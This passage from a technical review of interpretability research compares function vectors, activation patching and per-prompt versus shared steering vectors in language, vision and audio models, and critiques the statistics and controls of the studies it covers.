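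Adding the example vector and the instruction vector together usually worked better than adding either alone. Davidson and colleagues take this as evidence that the two contain complementary information, but a stronger intervention could have the same effect. Suppose the example vector is c + e and the instruction vector is c + d, where c is what they share. Their sum is 2c + e + d, which doubles the shared part. The right comparison is therefore with each vector added twice, 2c + 2e and 2c + 2d. In some models, this doubling worked about as well as the combination. At least part of the gain therefore comes from the stronger intervention, though Davidson and colleagues leave open how much.

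Luo, Darrell and Bar (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested a larger change of form in models that accept both images and text. They recorded a task vector in one modality and patched it into a query in the other. For instance, the donor might list countries and their capitals in words, while the recipient contains only a picture of a flag. The vectors produced correct answers in a range of tasks and model types. Vectors made from instructions alone also worked, as did vectors taken from a language model and inserted into the vision-language model fine-tuned from it.

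*Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations* reports that the donor's examples never included the item in the query, so the vector could not have just contained the answer. A text template also explains success on an image query less easily than it explains successful transfer between two prompts with arrows.

In this cross-modal setting, using one vector even worked better than putting the full task description in the prompt. A plausible reason is that the model handles a mixture of text examples and an image query badly, and using the vector avoids this mixture. The vector can't contain more information about the task than the text it came from, so extra information wouldn't explain the result. Luo and colleagues describe the vector as invariant to modality and format. Their transfer results support this in the sense that vectors from different sources have similar effects,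 but the vectors themselves could still differ.

### Multiple choice and "concept vectors"

In the image experiments, the form of the question varies but the answer is always text. A multiple-choice format also changes the answer, from a word to the letter of an option. *Causality ≠ Invariance* compares function vectors across three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. It uses seven concepts, including antonyms, synonyms, causes and plurals, with 50 prompts for each concept in each format, or 1,050 in total. The models are Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each in a small and a large size.

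Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, whereas vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in the largest Llama model. The multiple-choice vectors still grouped by concept to some extent, so they encoded the concept, but in a different direction from the open-ended vectors. Three of the important heads were the same in all three formats, but their outputs were also nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

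Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson then looked for heads that represent a concept in the same way regardless of format. For each head, they calculated the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of prompts. They ranked the heads by how well these similarities correlated with whether the two prompts shared a concept. They call the sum of the best heads' outputs a concept vector. These heads are in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but few heads are in both groups. In every model, the two top fives had no heads in common, and the two top 20s shared at most four.

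Their steering test uses a prompt with three examples of one concept, followed by two examples of English-to-French translation and a new English word. Models tend to translate the new word, and the vector should make them apply the earlier concept instead. The table shows the largest gains in probability in Llama 3.1 70B when the new word is "salty" and the right answer is an English antonym.

| Format of the donor prompts | Function vector | Concept vector |
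|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
| Open-ended French | "su", +31 points; "dou", +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | Opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

"Su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of the French antonyms "sucré" and "doux". The function vector therefore transferred both the antonym task and the foreign language. The multiple-choice vector mainly transferred the bracket before an option's letter.

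Concept vectors gave more consistent results across formats, though their gains were generally smaller. They can also adapt to the recipient prompt. In a Spanish version of the test, vectors from English antonyms led the model to Spanish antonyms. But concept vectors had little effect on prompts without examples, and patching their heads into corrupted prompts did not restore the task. *Causality ≠ Invariance* suggests that concept vectors can strengthen a task that the prompt already contains, while function vectors can introduce one.

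Patching single heads between formats suggests that function vectors transfer better than the bracket indicates. Patching the best head from a multiple-choice prompt into an open-ended English prompt raised the probability of the correct answer by 23 percentage points on average. In the other direction, the best head raised it by only two points. The multiple-choice activations must therefore contain something an open-ended prompt can use.

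The full vector may have produced a bracket because of its scale. In the 70B model, the steering vector is the sum of five heads multiplied by ten, which also amplifies any tendency to produce a bracket. Patching one head keeps the activation at its natural size, and the recipient's other heads can still supply the open-ended format. The weak transfer into multiple choice may have a different cause, because even with the answer "conceal", the model still has to find the letter next to it.

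### Translation into other languages

An English-to-French vector could encode the French language, the act of translating, or both. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) built function vectors from English-to-French, English-to-German and English-to-Spanish word pairs and tested each on ten target languages. They added the vectors to prompts without examples in three models of 2–3 billion parameters. For 120 new English words, they measured how far the correct translation moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens.

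The correct word moved up in all ten languages, with the largest gains in the middle layers. The three vectors also came from largely the same heads. All three shared eight of their top ten heads in Gemma-2-2B, seven in Llama-3.2-3B and six in Tiny Aya.

A word can gain a lot in rank, for example by climbing from 10,000th to 5,000th place, and still be far from being the answer. In Llama, the Spanish word for "password" gained 21 percentage points of probability, while the Chinese, Japanese and Czech words each gained half a point or less.

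The experiment also has no random vector for comparison. If an edit merely scrambled the ranking, words near the bottom would rise on average and words near the top would fall. Scrambling could therefore explain some of the large gains in Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and Chinese, where the correct word started low. It is a poor explanation for the gains in Spanish, French, German, Italian and Portuguese, because the correct word already ranked fairly high in those languages and still rose.

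Removing the vector's direction from the activations lowered the rank of correct translations, including those in languages other than the one the vector came from. Accuracy on 11 general benchmarks changed by at most three percentage points, so the removal didn't simply damage the model.

The words that gain most suggest a broader task than translation. In Gemma, the list of these words begins with "refrigerator" for "fridge" and "laptop" for "notebook". The vector may make the model restate the word's meaning, either in another language or with another English word.

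The function vector seems to determine the target language only in part. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed models towards French almost as strongly as those from French prompts did. The recipient prompts contained examples of translation into French, so the vector may have supplied "a foreign language" while the prompt determined which one. *Translation Heads* (2026) distinguishes heads for translation from heads for the target language. In Gemma-3-4B, vectors from the language heads decode to words such as "French", "Québec" and "France", and they resemble one another mainly when they share a target language.

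Unlike translation vectors, vectors built to represent a language transfer well between tasks but less well between languages. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) found that vectors from XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, raised scores on mathematics problems from 73.64 to 77.04, slightly above the 76.53 reached with the mathematics vectors. In its test of transfer between languages, the average score was 65.87 with the right language's vector, 63.59 with the nearest language's and 62.10 with the farthest language's. Random vectors scored 62.43, so most of the benefit depended on having the right language.

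### An operation carried from numbers to letters

The integers from 0 to 15 and the letters from a to p have the same structure if both sequences wrap around. Each has 16 members, and each member has one successor and one predecessor. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether the difference between two operations in one of these domains works in the other. The experiment also includes four-digit binary strings and a third operation, reflection, which turns x into 15 − x.

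Shan runs each number x through both operations and subtracts the activations:

Δ(x) = h(predecessor of x) − h(successor of x)

The next step adds Δ(x) to the model's activation on a letter prompt that asks for a successor. The letter's position, counting a as 0, is deliberately five higher than the number in the donor prompt, so the vector from 3 is added on the prompt about i. The model would normally answer j. If the vector carries the change from successor to predecessor, it should shift probability from j to h. If it carried only the donor's answer, 2, there would be no obvious reason to expect that shift.

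Shan fixed the comparisons and success criteria in advance and used one set of inputs to choose the layers and another to confirm the results. The chosen layers, 20 and 21, come just before the layer at which the answer itself begins to transfer. This choice of layers avoids the main problem with Kim's test of pairings, where a late patch may have copied the answer.

Of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations, only one passed on both sets of inputs. It was the change from successor to predecessor between integers and letters, tested in both directions. Most of the others never qualified for the transfer test, which required the model to first answer at least 14 of 16 unedited prompts correctly for each operation in each domain. On the first set, 12 combinations qualified and five of them passed. On the second, six qualified and three passed. Of the five that passed on the first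 set, two did not qualify on the second, and two qualified but failed the same statistical test.

In the successful combination, the added vector closed 55% of the gap between the model's preferences under the two operations. Random vectors of equal norm closed about 3%, and vectors for the wrong change of operation closed 29%. So the right operation matters, but about half of the effect doesn't depend on it. Some wrong vectors may partly work because they share a component with the right one. For example, a successor-to-reflection vector also subtracts the successor. Shan repeated the experiment on the same model and data with different software and obtained identical estimates, which helps rule out a bug.

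The experiment bears on whether an operation is a fixed direction or depends on the input. Each vector can be split into an average over all 16 numbers and a remainder:

Δ(x) = Δ̄ + δ(x)

Averaging would leave only the fixed direction Δ̄, but Shan's method also preserves δ(x), the part that varies with the number.

It can't yet show that this part contributes anything, because Δ̄ alone might produce the whole effect. The wrong-operation control doesn't rule this out, since it changes the operation but not the number. An experimenter could settle this by comparing Δ(x) with Δ̄ and with the same operation's vector from a different number. If all three worked equally well, a fixed direction would be enough.

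The shift of five letters even gives some reason to expect this. The model has no natural link between 3 and i, so it's unclear why content specific to 3 should help it find the letter before i. Shan describes the result only as consistent with an input-dependent contrast, and it is equally consistent with a fixed direction.

### How different vectors can have the same effect

Luo's transfers across modalities and Nadaf's across templates suggest that a vector carries the task in a form other prompts can use. This is compatible with Davidson finding different heads and Opiełka finding nearly orthogonal vectors, because vectors can have similar effects without being similar.

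Take two vectors for the same task in different forms, u = c + p and w = c + q. Let the shared part c have length 1, let p and q each have length 3, and let all three be perpendicular. Then

cos(u, w) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

The two vectors are 84 degrees apart, and the form-specific parts account for 90% of each vector's squared length. But if later layers respond only to the shared part, c, the form-specific parts have no influence and both vectors have exactly the same effect.

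*Causality ≠ Invariance* argues that a concept shared across formats should show up in the cosine similarity. It will if the shared part is large. But the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 entries, so two random directions typically have a cosine of around 0.01. A cosine of 0.1 would be well above that, though it would look close to zero on most plots. A better test would estimate the part that a concept's vectors share across formats, then insert that part alone. Removing it from the vectors should also stop transfer between formats.

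If later layers do respond to p and q, transfer can fail even though c is present. This is a natural explanation for Opiełka's bracket. Whether transfer works would then depend on the strength of the vector and on what else the recipient contains. Different heads can also write similar information into the residual stream, so a small overlap between two sets of heads doesn't show that the sets write different information. Davidson and colleagues found that the few heads shared by instructions and examples gave more similar outputs for the two in later layers, which fits the idea that the two routes partly converge.

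The tests also differ in how much information about the task the vector has to provide. Nadaf's recipient prompts name the task, and Opiełka's contain examples of it. Davidson's bare queries do neither, so success on them is better evidence that the vector itself contains the task. The prompt's content can matter a lot, as with concept vectors, which steer well when the prompt contains the concept and hardly at all when it doesn't.

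Transfer seems to survive changes to the question better than changes to the answer. It worked across templates and modalities when the required answer stayed the same, but a multiple-choice donor produced a bracket and a French donor produced French. This pattern resembles the account of output templates in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*. Shan's transfer from numbers to letters is a partial exception because the answers use different symbols.

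Question format and answer form usually change together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Opiełka and colleagues separated them in one comparison, where the model answered multiple-choice questions with words instead of letters. Function vectors still grouped by question format, so answer form can't explain all the differences between them. This comparison measured only how similar the vectors were. Whether vectors from these prompts would transfer better to open-ended prompts than vectors from prompts answered with letters is still untested.

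## When does a transferred activation carry one prompt's own content?

A vector transfers between wordings or languages when it doesn't carry the details of its prompt. If it carries content specific to one prompt, transfer should work with a donor that matches the recipient and fail, at the same layer and position, with a donor from another prompt of the same kind.

In patching, the matched donor is an improved version of the recipient. Researchers have obtained it by removing a misleading word, rerunning the prompt until the model answers correctly, or adding examples.

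### Words with a conflicting definition

*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* gives familiar words new meanings. One prompt describes a game in which "small" means "big" and asks for a synonym of "small" in this game. The right answer is "big", but the usual meaning of "small" favours "tiny". The matched donor prompt replaces "small" with a neutral word such as "item" in both places, which removes the bias towards "tiny". The score is the share of the lost margin between "big" and "tiny" that a patch restores.

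The patch covers three positions: the defined word, the word that gives its new meaning ("big"), and the defined word again in the question. In five models with 1–2 billion parameters, patches from the same item restored 0.92 to 1.06 of the margin on average. Patches from a different item lowered the margin further. Over 50 random reassignments per model, the mean score ranged from −0.58 to −4.16 across models, and even the best reassignment scored below zero in every model.

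A second experiment changes only the activation at "big". The two occurrences of the defined word keep their matched donor.

| Model | "Big" not patched | "Big" from the same item | "Big" from another item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.89 | 0.99 | −4.26 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.59 | 0.92 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.69 | 1.05 | −0.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.68 | 1.04 | −2.43 |
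| OLMo-1B | 0.87 | 1.06 | −1.14 |

Exchanging this one activation lowered the score about as much as exchanging all three, and it did so in all 142 combinations of item and model. But the first column shows that most of the gap between own and foreign donors arises because the foreign activation lowers the score. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the matched activation adds about 0.1 to the score reached with the other two positions alone, while a foreign one subtracts more than 5.

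A simple explanation for the harm is that the patch replaces one of the recipient's words. A donor from "hot means cold" puts the activation for "cold" where the recipient has "big". In three of the five models the patch goes in at layer 2 or 3, where an activation is probably still close to the representation of its word. The patch then amounts to rewriting the definition as "small means cold", which makes "big" less likely. The logits fit this explanation. Compared with the matched activation, the foreign one lowered the logit of the right answer by a further 6.3 to 15.1, but those of "tiny" and its equivalents by only 2.1 to 2.7.

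The activation at "big" is specific to its prompt at least in that it is about "big". It is still unclear whether it also holds the link to "small". The paper lacks a same-answer donor, such as one from "little means big", which would help answer this. If that donor worked as well as the matched donor, the activation would seem to carry the word and not the link. The experimenters could also check whether "cold" becomes more likely after the patch, since their score tracks only the recipient's two candidate answers.

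The matched donor can also fail if the patch covers only part of what has to change. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching only the defined word scored −2.46 and patching only the question word scored −2.35, but patching both scored 0.89. When only the question word is patched, the definition is of "small" but the question is in effect about "item", so the definition no longer applies. In Gemma-2-2B, patched at layer 12, patching a single position never did harm, but the best position restored only 0.30. An experimenter who moved a single vector might have concluded that these prompts have no transferable content.

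### Correct and hallucinated runs of one prompt

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, gets a matched donor without editing the prompt. Akarlar sampled 20 answers to each of 61 prompts from Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 27 prompts, the model gave at least two correct and at least two hallucinated answers. Asked for the capital of Myanmar, for example, it sometimes wrote Naypyidaw and sometimes Yangon. Akarlar then patched one activation from a correct run into a hallucinated run of the same prompt, just after the first generated token.

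| Source of the patch | Hallucinated runs corrected | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correct run of the same prompt | 33.3% | 24 |
| Correct run of a different prompt | 12.5% | 48 |
| Another hallucinated run of the same prompt | 12.5% | 24 |
| No patch, prompt run again | 10.4% | 48 |

Akarlar calls the effect prompt-specific. That claim depends on the first two rows, which are eight corrections in 24 trials against six in 48. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p = 0.056. (Against no patch, the matched donor reaches p = 0.025.)

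Even that borderline result deserves little weight, because 33.3% is the best of 28 layers and the average over all layers was 16.0%. If the true rate were 16% at every layer and the trials were independent, the best layer would reach at least eight corrections in 24 more than half the time.

The controls may come from a different layer than the 33.3%, which was measured at layer 24, because the caption of the controls table gives layer 20. At layer 20, the matched patch corrected 20.8% of runs in the comparison of layers, and 29.2% and 12.5% in two other experiments that seem to use the same setting. With 20.8% (five of 24) in place of 33.3%, Fisher's test gives p of about 0.49. The 24 trials also come from only eight prompts, with three trials each.

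Akarlar calls the best-layer results exploratory and asks for at least 100 trials per condition, with the layer fixed in advance. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that the effect is prompt-specific is a hypothesis, because the data fit both a sizeable advantage for the matched donor and no advantage.

Even a confirmed advantage would not show what the patch carries. The two runs have usually produced different words by the first generated token, so the correct run's activation may encode little more than the first token of "Naypyidaw", which an activation from a correct run about Kazakhstan would not contain.

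Patches in the other direction, from a hallucinated run into a correct one, ruined the answer in 54–88% of trials, depending on the layer. Akarlar infers that hallucination is a stable state, easy to enter and hard to leave. But the paper reports control donors only for patches that correct hallucinations. Since only 10.4% of fresh runs were correct, a patch that merely disturbed a correct run might also produce many hallucinations.

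### Heads for the rule and heads for the words

Wessel has much larger samples, with 200 prompts per condition, and patches selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. The task is the completion of ABA and ABB patterns. The matched donor has ten examples, the last of which is the recipient's only example. The "shuffled-token donor" follows the same rule with entirely different words, so it is a same-task donor in the sense used here. (The name is a little misleading, because its examples are intact.)

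The heads fall into three groups. Abstraction heads turn the words of each example into variables such as A and B. Induction heads continue the pattern of variables, and retrieval heads turn the predicted variable back into a word. The table gives accuracy on ABA prompts with one example.

| Patched heads and donor | Gemma 2-2B | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen 3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
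| Abstraction, matched | 19.5% | 82.0% | 57.0% |
| Induction, matched | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Induction, different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |
| Retrieval, matched | 67.0% | 84.5% | 86.0% |
| All three groups, matched | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
| Random other heads | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |

The induction heads carry the rule, since donors with different words raised accuracy in all three models. Matched donors did better than those donors by 16.5 percentage points in Gemma and 26.5 in Qwen, differences too large to attribute to chance with 200 prompts. This may be because the heads also carry information about the particular words, as Wessel suggests, or because the answer from a donor with different words interferes.

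Wessel's method of selecting induction heads gives further evidence that these heads carry the rule. Suppose the donor follows ABA and ends in "lamp, key", while the recipient follows ABB and ends in "key, lamp". The answer to both prompts is "lamp", so transferring a head's activation would change nothing if it carried the donor's answer. If it carried the rule ABA, the recipient should instead answer "key", which is not the answer to either prompt.

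Retrieval heads are selected by keeping the rule fixed and swapping the words in the query. A head scores well if the patch moves the model towards the word that correctly answers the donor's query, so these heads carry particular words almost by definition. Wessel tested shuffled-token donors only on induction heads, so there are no accuracy figures for retrieval or abstraction heads with these donors.

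An experiment with function vectors supports the same division of labour. The vector contains little about particular words because it is averaged over prompts, yet it raised Gemma's accuracy on ABA from 1% to 86% without any examples. Accuracy was only 13% with the retrieval heads disabled and 65% with the induction heads disabled. The vector apparently supplies the rule, and the retrieval heads then find the right word in the recipient's text.

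Wessel also argues that the matched patches don't just insert the answer, because accuracy would then reach the 99% that Gemma achieves with ten examples, but it is only 87.5%. This argument is weaker because the patch leaves the other heads unchanged, and on some prompts their output may still raise the wrong word's score enough to outweigh an inserted answer.

### Answer, input or intermediate result

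An activation can be specific to its prompt because it holds the answer, a copy of something in the input, or an intermediate result that the model has computed and still needs. A matched donor usually shares all three with the recipient and a foreign donor usually shares none, so comparing the two donors can't distinguish between these possibilities. Kim's patch between basketball and tennis had the same problem.

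He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, distinguish transfer of the donor's answer from transfer of its other content by choosing donors for which each hypothesis predicts a different output. The question is where the football is. In the recipient prompt, Jeff has it in the room and Bill is in the hospital. In the donor prompt, Bill has it in the kitchen. After the patch, "room" means the transferred activation had no effect on the answer, and "kitchen" means the model output the donor's answer. "Hospital" means the model used the name Bill from the donor and retrieved his location from the recipient prompt.

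They show why this matters with two small networks made of communicating modules, which differ only in their training data. Both answer at least 511 of 512 questions correctly, and both fail when the channel between the modules is cut. An ordinary patch, in which "kitchen" and "hospital" would be the same word, moves both networks to the donor's answer every time. With three distinct answers, one network gives the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases and the other gives the combined answer in all 512. In a small test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to look up a name in a table of codes, the patch raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128.

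The combined answer rules out a copied answer but not a copied input, since "Bill" is a word in the donor's prompt. Arithmetic can also rule out a copied input, because an intermediate sum need not appear in the text. In an invented example, the recipient adds 2 + 3 to get 5, then adds 1 to get 6. The table shows what it would answer after patches from two donors.

| What the patch carries | Donor: 1 + 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6 | Donor: 1 + 4 = 5, then 3 + 5 = 8 |
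|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 6 | 6 |
| The donor's answer | 6 | 8 |
| The donor's intermediate sum | 4 | 6 |
| Only the second digit | 5 | 7 |

The first donor has the recipient's answer but a different intermediate sum, and the second has the recipient's intermediate sum but a different answer. Each hypothesis predicts a different pair of outputs. But a patch that carries both digits gives the same outputs as one that carries their sum. No choice of donor can distinguish these two cases, so the experimenter has to remove the copied digits from the patch.

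*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tests this on two-step sums in Qwen2.5-7B, using pairs of problems with equal answers but different intermediate sums. Replacing the whole activation at the last digit of the first sum produced the answer predicted by the donor's intermediate sum in 87% of pairs. Replacing only the directions that encode the copied digit did so in 88%, while replacing the directions for the sum, with the copied digits removed, did so in 4%. This suggests that the whole-activation patch mostly transferred the input rather than the computed sum.

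Merin then replaced the activations at all five positions between the first sum and the token just before the answer, at every layer. The predicted answer appeared in only 0.2–0.3% of pairs, compared with 88–90% for a patch at the digit's own token. The model does not seem to carry the intermediate sum forward on its own. When the two prompts had different answers, the patch produced the donor's answer in 8% of cases, so the model may weakly carry the answer itself before writing it. This effect can't be detected in pairs with equal answers, because the donor's answer is the same as the original.

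### The same site at different depths

The kind of content transferred also changes with the layer, as in Variengien and Winsor's experiment. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports patches at the last token of prompts whose answers are drinks. Between layers 34 and 52, the patch carries a pointer, so the model outputs whichever drink is in the recipient's text at the place the donor indicates. In the deepest layers, the patch carries the donor's own drink, so the answer changes from "coffee" to "tea". *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports the same order in a model that transcribes letters from the panels of an image. An activation copied at a comma redirects the model to the donor's next panel at layers 22–28 and transfers the donor's letter itself from layer 30 onward.

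*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) guards against late copying by giving donor and recipient different lookup tables. If the patch carries the hidden variable, the recipient's table should turn it into a particular wrong answer that appears nowhere in the donor's prompt. The paper treats layers 36–42 as interpretable because in deeper layers the donor's symbol replaces the recipient's.

A pointer depends on the recipient's text, so masking that text can reveal whether the patch also holds a value. In *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (2026), the recipient prompt calculates a = b + 1 with b = 18, and the donor prompt is identical except that b = 22. When the lines that state the values are masked, the answer 23 can come only from the transferred activations. Mistral-7B showed this effect weakly before it was trained to read from such activations, and more strongly afterward.

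The effect of a transfer depends on position as much as depth. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies models that reason through a series of internal vectors before they answer. Swapping in the donor's activation at the start of the series produced the donor's answer in 90.1% of cases, but swapping at the fifth vector did so in only 0.5%. The donor and recipient shared their final input, so transferring an intermediate state would have produced the same output as transferring the answer, and we can't tell from the 90.1% figure which was transferred.

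Merin's clearest case of an intermediate result also depends on position. Qwen2.5-7B completes "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is" without naming the country. Patching in the activation at the city's last token from a prompt about a city in another country made the model answer with that country's capital in 82–84% of prompts at layers 4–12. Replacing only the directions for the country, with the city's name removed, still worked in 79% of pairs, while replacing the directions for the name had no effect. At the prompt's last token, a simple classifier could identify the country 92–100% of the time from layer 12 on, but patching the whole activation there had no effect through layer 20.

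When both cities were in the same country, the patch left the answer unchanged. The activation therefore carries more than the task, but different prompts can share this extra content. An activation from a prompt about Lyon should work as well in a prompt about Marseille as that prompt's own activation does. A donor drawn at random from other prompts would nearly always be about a city in another country, so the patch would fail to preserve the answer. The experimenter could then easily mistake a fact shared by many prompts for content specific to one.

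## Do per-prompt steering vectors do more than a shared one?

A per-prompt steering vector takes extra computation for every input, so it's only worth making if it does something that one shared vector can't. In a recent study of a model that reads images, a prompt's own vector did better than the average vector, but most of the advantage may come from information that many prompts share. In another recent study, of four audio models, neither kind was consistently better. Neither study reports giving one prompt another prompt's vector, so it is unclear whether per-prompt vectors contain anything that helps only with their own prompt.

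### Making a vector for each prompt

Parekh and colleagues subtract the activation for an undesired completion from the one for a desired completion, and add the difference back while the model answers the original input. They call this prompt-to-steer. Its drawback is that someone has to know the desired completion before the model has answered. If the question is whether an image contains a couch, the desired completion begins with the correct answer. They therefore treat prompt-to-steer as an ideal case, and train a small network g to predict the vector z(X) from h(X), the activation at the last token of the plain query. In its simplest form, training minimises the average of

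‖z(X) − g(h(X))‖²

over the training inputs. The network has two layers and 100 hidden units, and takes about a minute or less to train. For a new input, they add its output, multiplied by a strength, at every token the model generates. They call this second method learn-to-steer.

Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, steer audio models to reason step by step about spoken questions, without needing correct answers. They run the model once with a short cue to reason this way and once without it. They take the activations at the last prompt token in the last few layers, subtract the uncued run's from the cued run's, and add the difference in the same layers while the model answers. They then rescale each edited activation to its original length.

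### Safety: one vector per prompt or one per kind of prompt?

In the safety experiment, every image has an activity's name printed at the bottom, and the text asks for the steps to carry it out. In nine scenarios the activity is illegal or harmful, and the model should decline. In the other three (legal, financial and health advice), it should refer the user to an expert. The unsafe score below is the share of responses that a classifier rates as unsafe, averaged over thresholds of 0.5 and above. For each method, Parekh and colleagues used the highest steering strength that kept the loss in response quality below 10%.

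| Vector | Unsafe score | Refers to an expert | Quality (0–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.276 | 0.250 | 6.92 |
| Random, same length | 0.183 | 0.224 | 6.36 |
| Average, all completions | 0.161 | 0.329 | 6.61 |
| Average, harm completions only | 0.089 | 0.276 | 6.42 |
| Predicted by the network | 0.082 | 0.395 | 6.56 |
| The prompt's own | 0.094 | 0.382 | 6.49 |

Random vectors achieved about four-fifths of the average vector's reduction in unsafe responses, so much of that reduction doesn't depend on any information in the vector. The prompt's own vector did much better than the average over all completions, but no better than another shared vector built only from completions that treat the request as harmful or as safe. The network's predictions didn't differ significantly from that shared vector either (p = 0.75).

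The per-prompt methods had the highest scores for referring users to experts. All six referral scores are multiples of 1/76, which suggests a test set of 76 questions. If so, the prompt's own vector produced 29 referrals, only four more than the average vector.

Another, simpler explanation for this advantage may be that the per-prompt method just uses the right one of three directions. Parekh and colleagues used separate completions for harmful activities, for legal and financial advice, and for health advice. Vectors were very similar only when they were built from the same completions, so averaging them all mixes three directions. A baseline with three averages, one for each set of completions, would have tested this explanation, but the study doesn't include one.

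*IDEEA* (2026) is similar to this missing baseline. It clusters activations, derives one direction from each matched pair of clusters, and uses the activation at each input's last token to choose a direction. One of its two selection rules picks the nearest cluster. Steering can therefore adapt to the input without using anything unique to one prompt.

The vectors hold some information about the input that doesn't come from the choice of completions. When Parekh and colleagues used identical completions for every prompt, the vectors still clustered by scenario in a t-SNE plot, though imperfectly. But many prompts share a scenario, so this clustering doesn't show that the vectors hold information specific to individual prompts.

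### When the vector contains the answer

In the second experiment, the model answers yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. The three sets of questions differ in how the test's designers chose the absent objects. The table gives accuracy.

| Question set | No vector | Random | Average | Predicted | Own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.1% | 83.7% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 89.9% |
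| Popular | 80.2% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 88.3% |
| Adversarial | 77.0% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

The prompt's own vector beat the average by six to ten percentage points. But the own vector comes from a completion that starts with the correct answer, minus one that starts with the wrong answer. If the correct answer is "yes", the vector contains the difference between "yes" and "no", and if the correct answer is "no", it contains the reverse. We can write this as

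z(X) = s(X)·u + r(X)

where u is the direction from "no" to "yes", s(X) is +1 or −1 depending on the correct answer, and r(X) is everything else. Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so u cancels out of the average. Parekh and colleagues attribute the average's failure to the variety of objects in the prompts. The cancellation would be enough to explain it, even if every question were about the same object.

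The comparison between own and average vectors may therefore mostly measure how much it helps to give the model the answer. The network's predictions are better evidence because the network doesn't receive the correct answer for a test question, and they still improved accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points over the model without a vector. But the network learned from correct answers to 70% of the questions, so it may be a classifier that detects from the activation whether the object is present and pushes the model towards "yes" or "no". If the split separated questions but not images, the network may also have trained on other questions about the test images.

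A fairer baseline would train a classifier to predict s(X) and multiply its prediction by a single shared direction u, using only one bit of information per prompt. If this baseline matched the network, the rest of z(X) would be unnecessary for these questions.

Captioning has no yes-or-no answer for a vector to encode. In a captioning test on 500 images, the network's vectors lowered both measures of hallucinated objects by only about one point. The test didn't include a shared vector for comparison.

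### Vectors without the answer

The audio study compares each question's own vector with two shared vectors, each averaged over 100 problems from a separate mathematics dataset. One shared vector comes from spoken versions of the problems and the other from text. The table shows overall accuracy on four tests of spoken mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt only | Own vector | Shared, from speech | Shared, from text |
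|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral | 50.7% | 55.0% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 57.9% | 59.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.7% | 78.5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5% | 33.4% | 31.9% | 35.9% |

The average gains were 1.9 points for the per-prompt vectors, 1.4 for the shared speech vectors and 2.5 for the shared text vectors. The differences are small, and the ranking varies by model. In Voxtral, a shared vector built from ten text problems worked almost as well as one built from all 100. Most of the useful content therefore seems to be common to many problems and not specific to speech.

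These results don't rule out useful content specific to each question. Averaging removes that content but also removes noise, so the harm and the benefit could cancel. Zheng and colleagues' comparison of averaged and unaveraged vectors is ambiguous for the same reason.

Ieong and colleagues also found that own vectors are harder to tune. As they raised the strength in Voxtral, accuracy peaked early and fell quickly with own vectors but stayed fairly stable with shared ones. They suggest that large strengths over-amplify changes specific to the input. Own vectors may also be longer, so the same strength pushes the model harder. Plotting accuracy against the size of the push, α‖v‖, would show which explanation is right. In three of the four models, the strength chosen for own vectors was the lowest one tested, so an even weaker push might have worked better.

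### What a swap would add

An own vector differs from an average in length as well as content. Suppose n vectors z(i) all have length r, and their average is m. The average cosine similarity between the vectors and m is then

(1/n) Σ z(i)·m / (r‖m‖) = ‖m‖² / (r‖m‖) = ‖m‖ / r

This similarity equals the length of the average divided by the length of a single vector. It was 0.73 in the safety experiment, so the average was probably about a quarter shorter than a typical prompt's own vector.

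Tuning the strength of each method separately can correct for this, as Ieong and colleagues did, and Parekh and colleagues did for safety. But the prompts' own vectors also differ in length, so they push some prompts harder than others, which a shared vector at a single strength can't reproduce. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) discusses several methods that adapt only the strength to the input, including one that only decides whether to intervene. If such a method worked as well as the prompts' own vectors, the benefit would come from adjusting how hard to push each prompt, and a shared direction would be enough.

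Shuffling the vectors within a task so that no prompt keeps its own (a derangement), and matching their lengths, avoids most of these problems, because none of the vectors is an average and they differ only in the prompt they came from.

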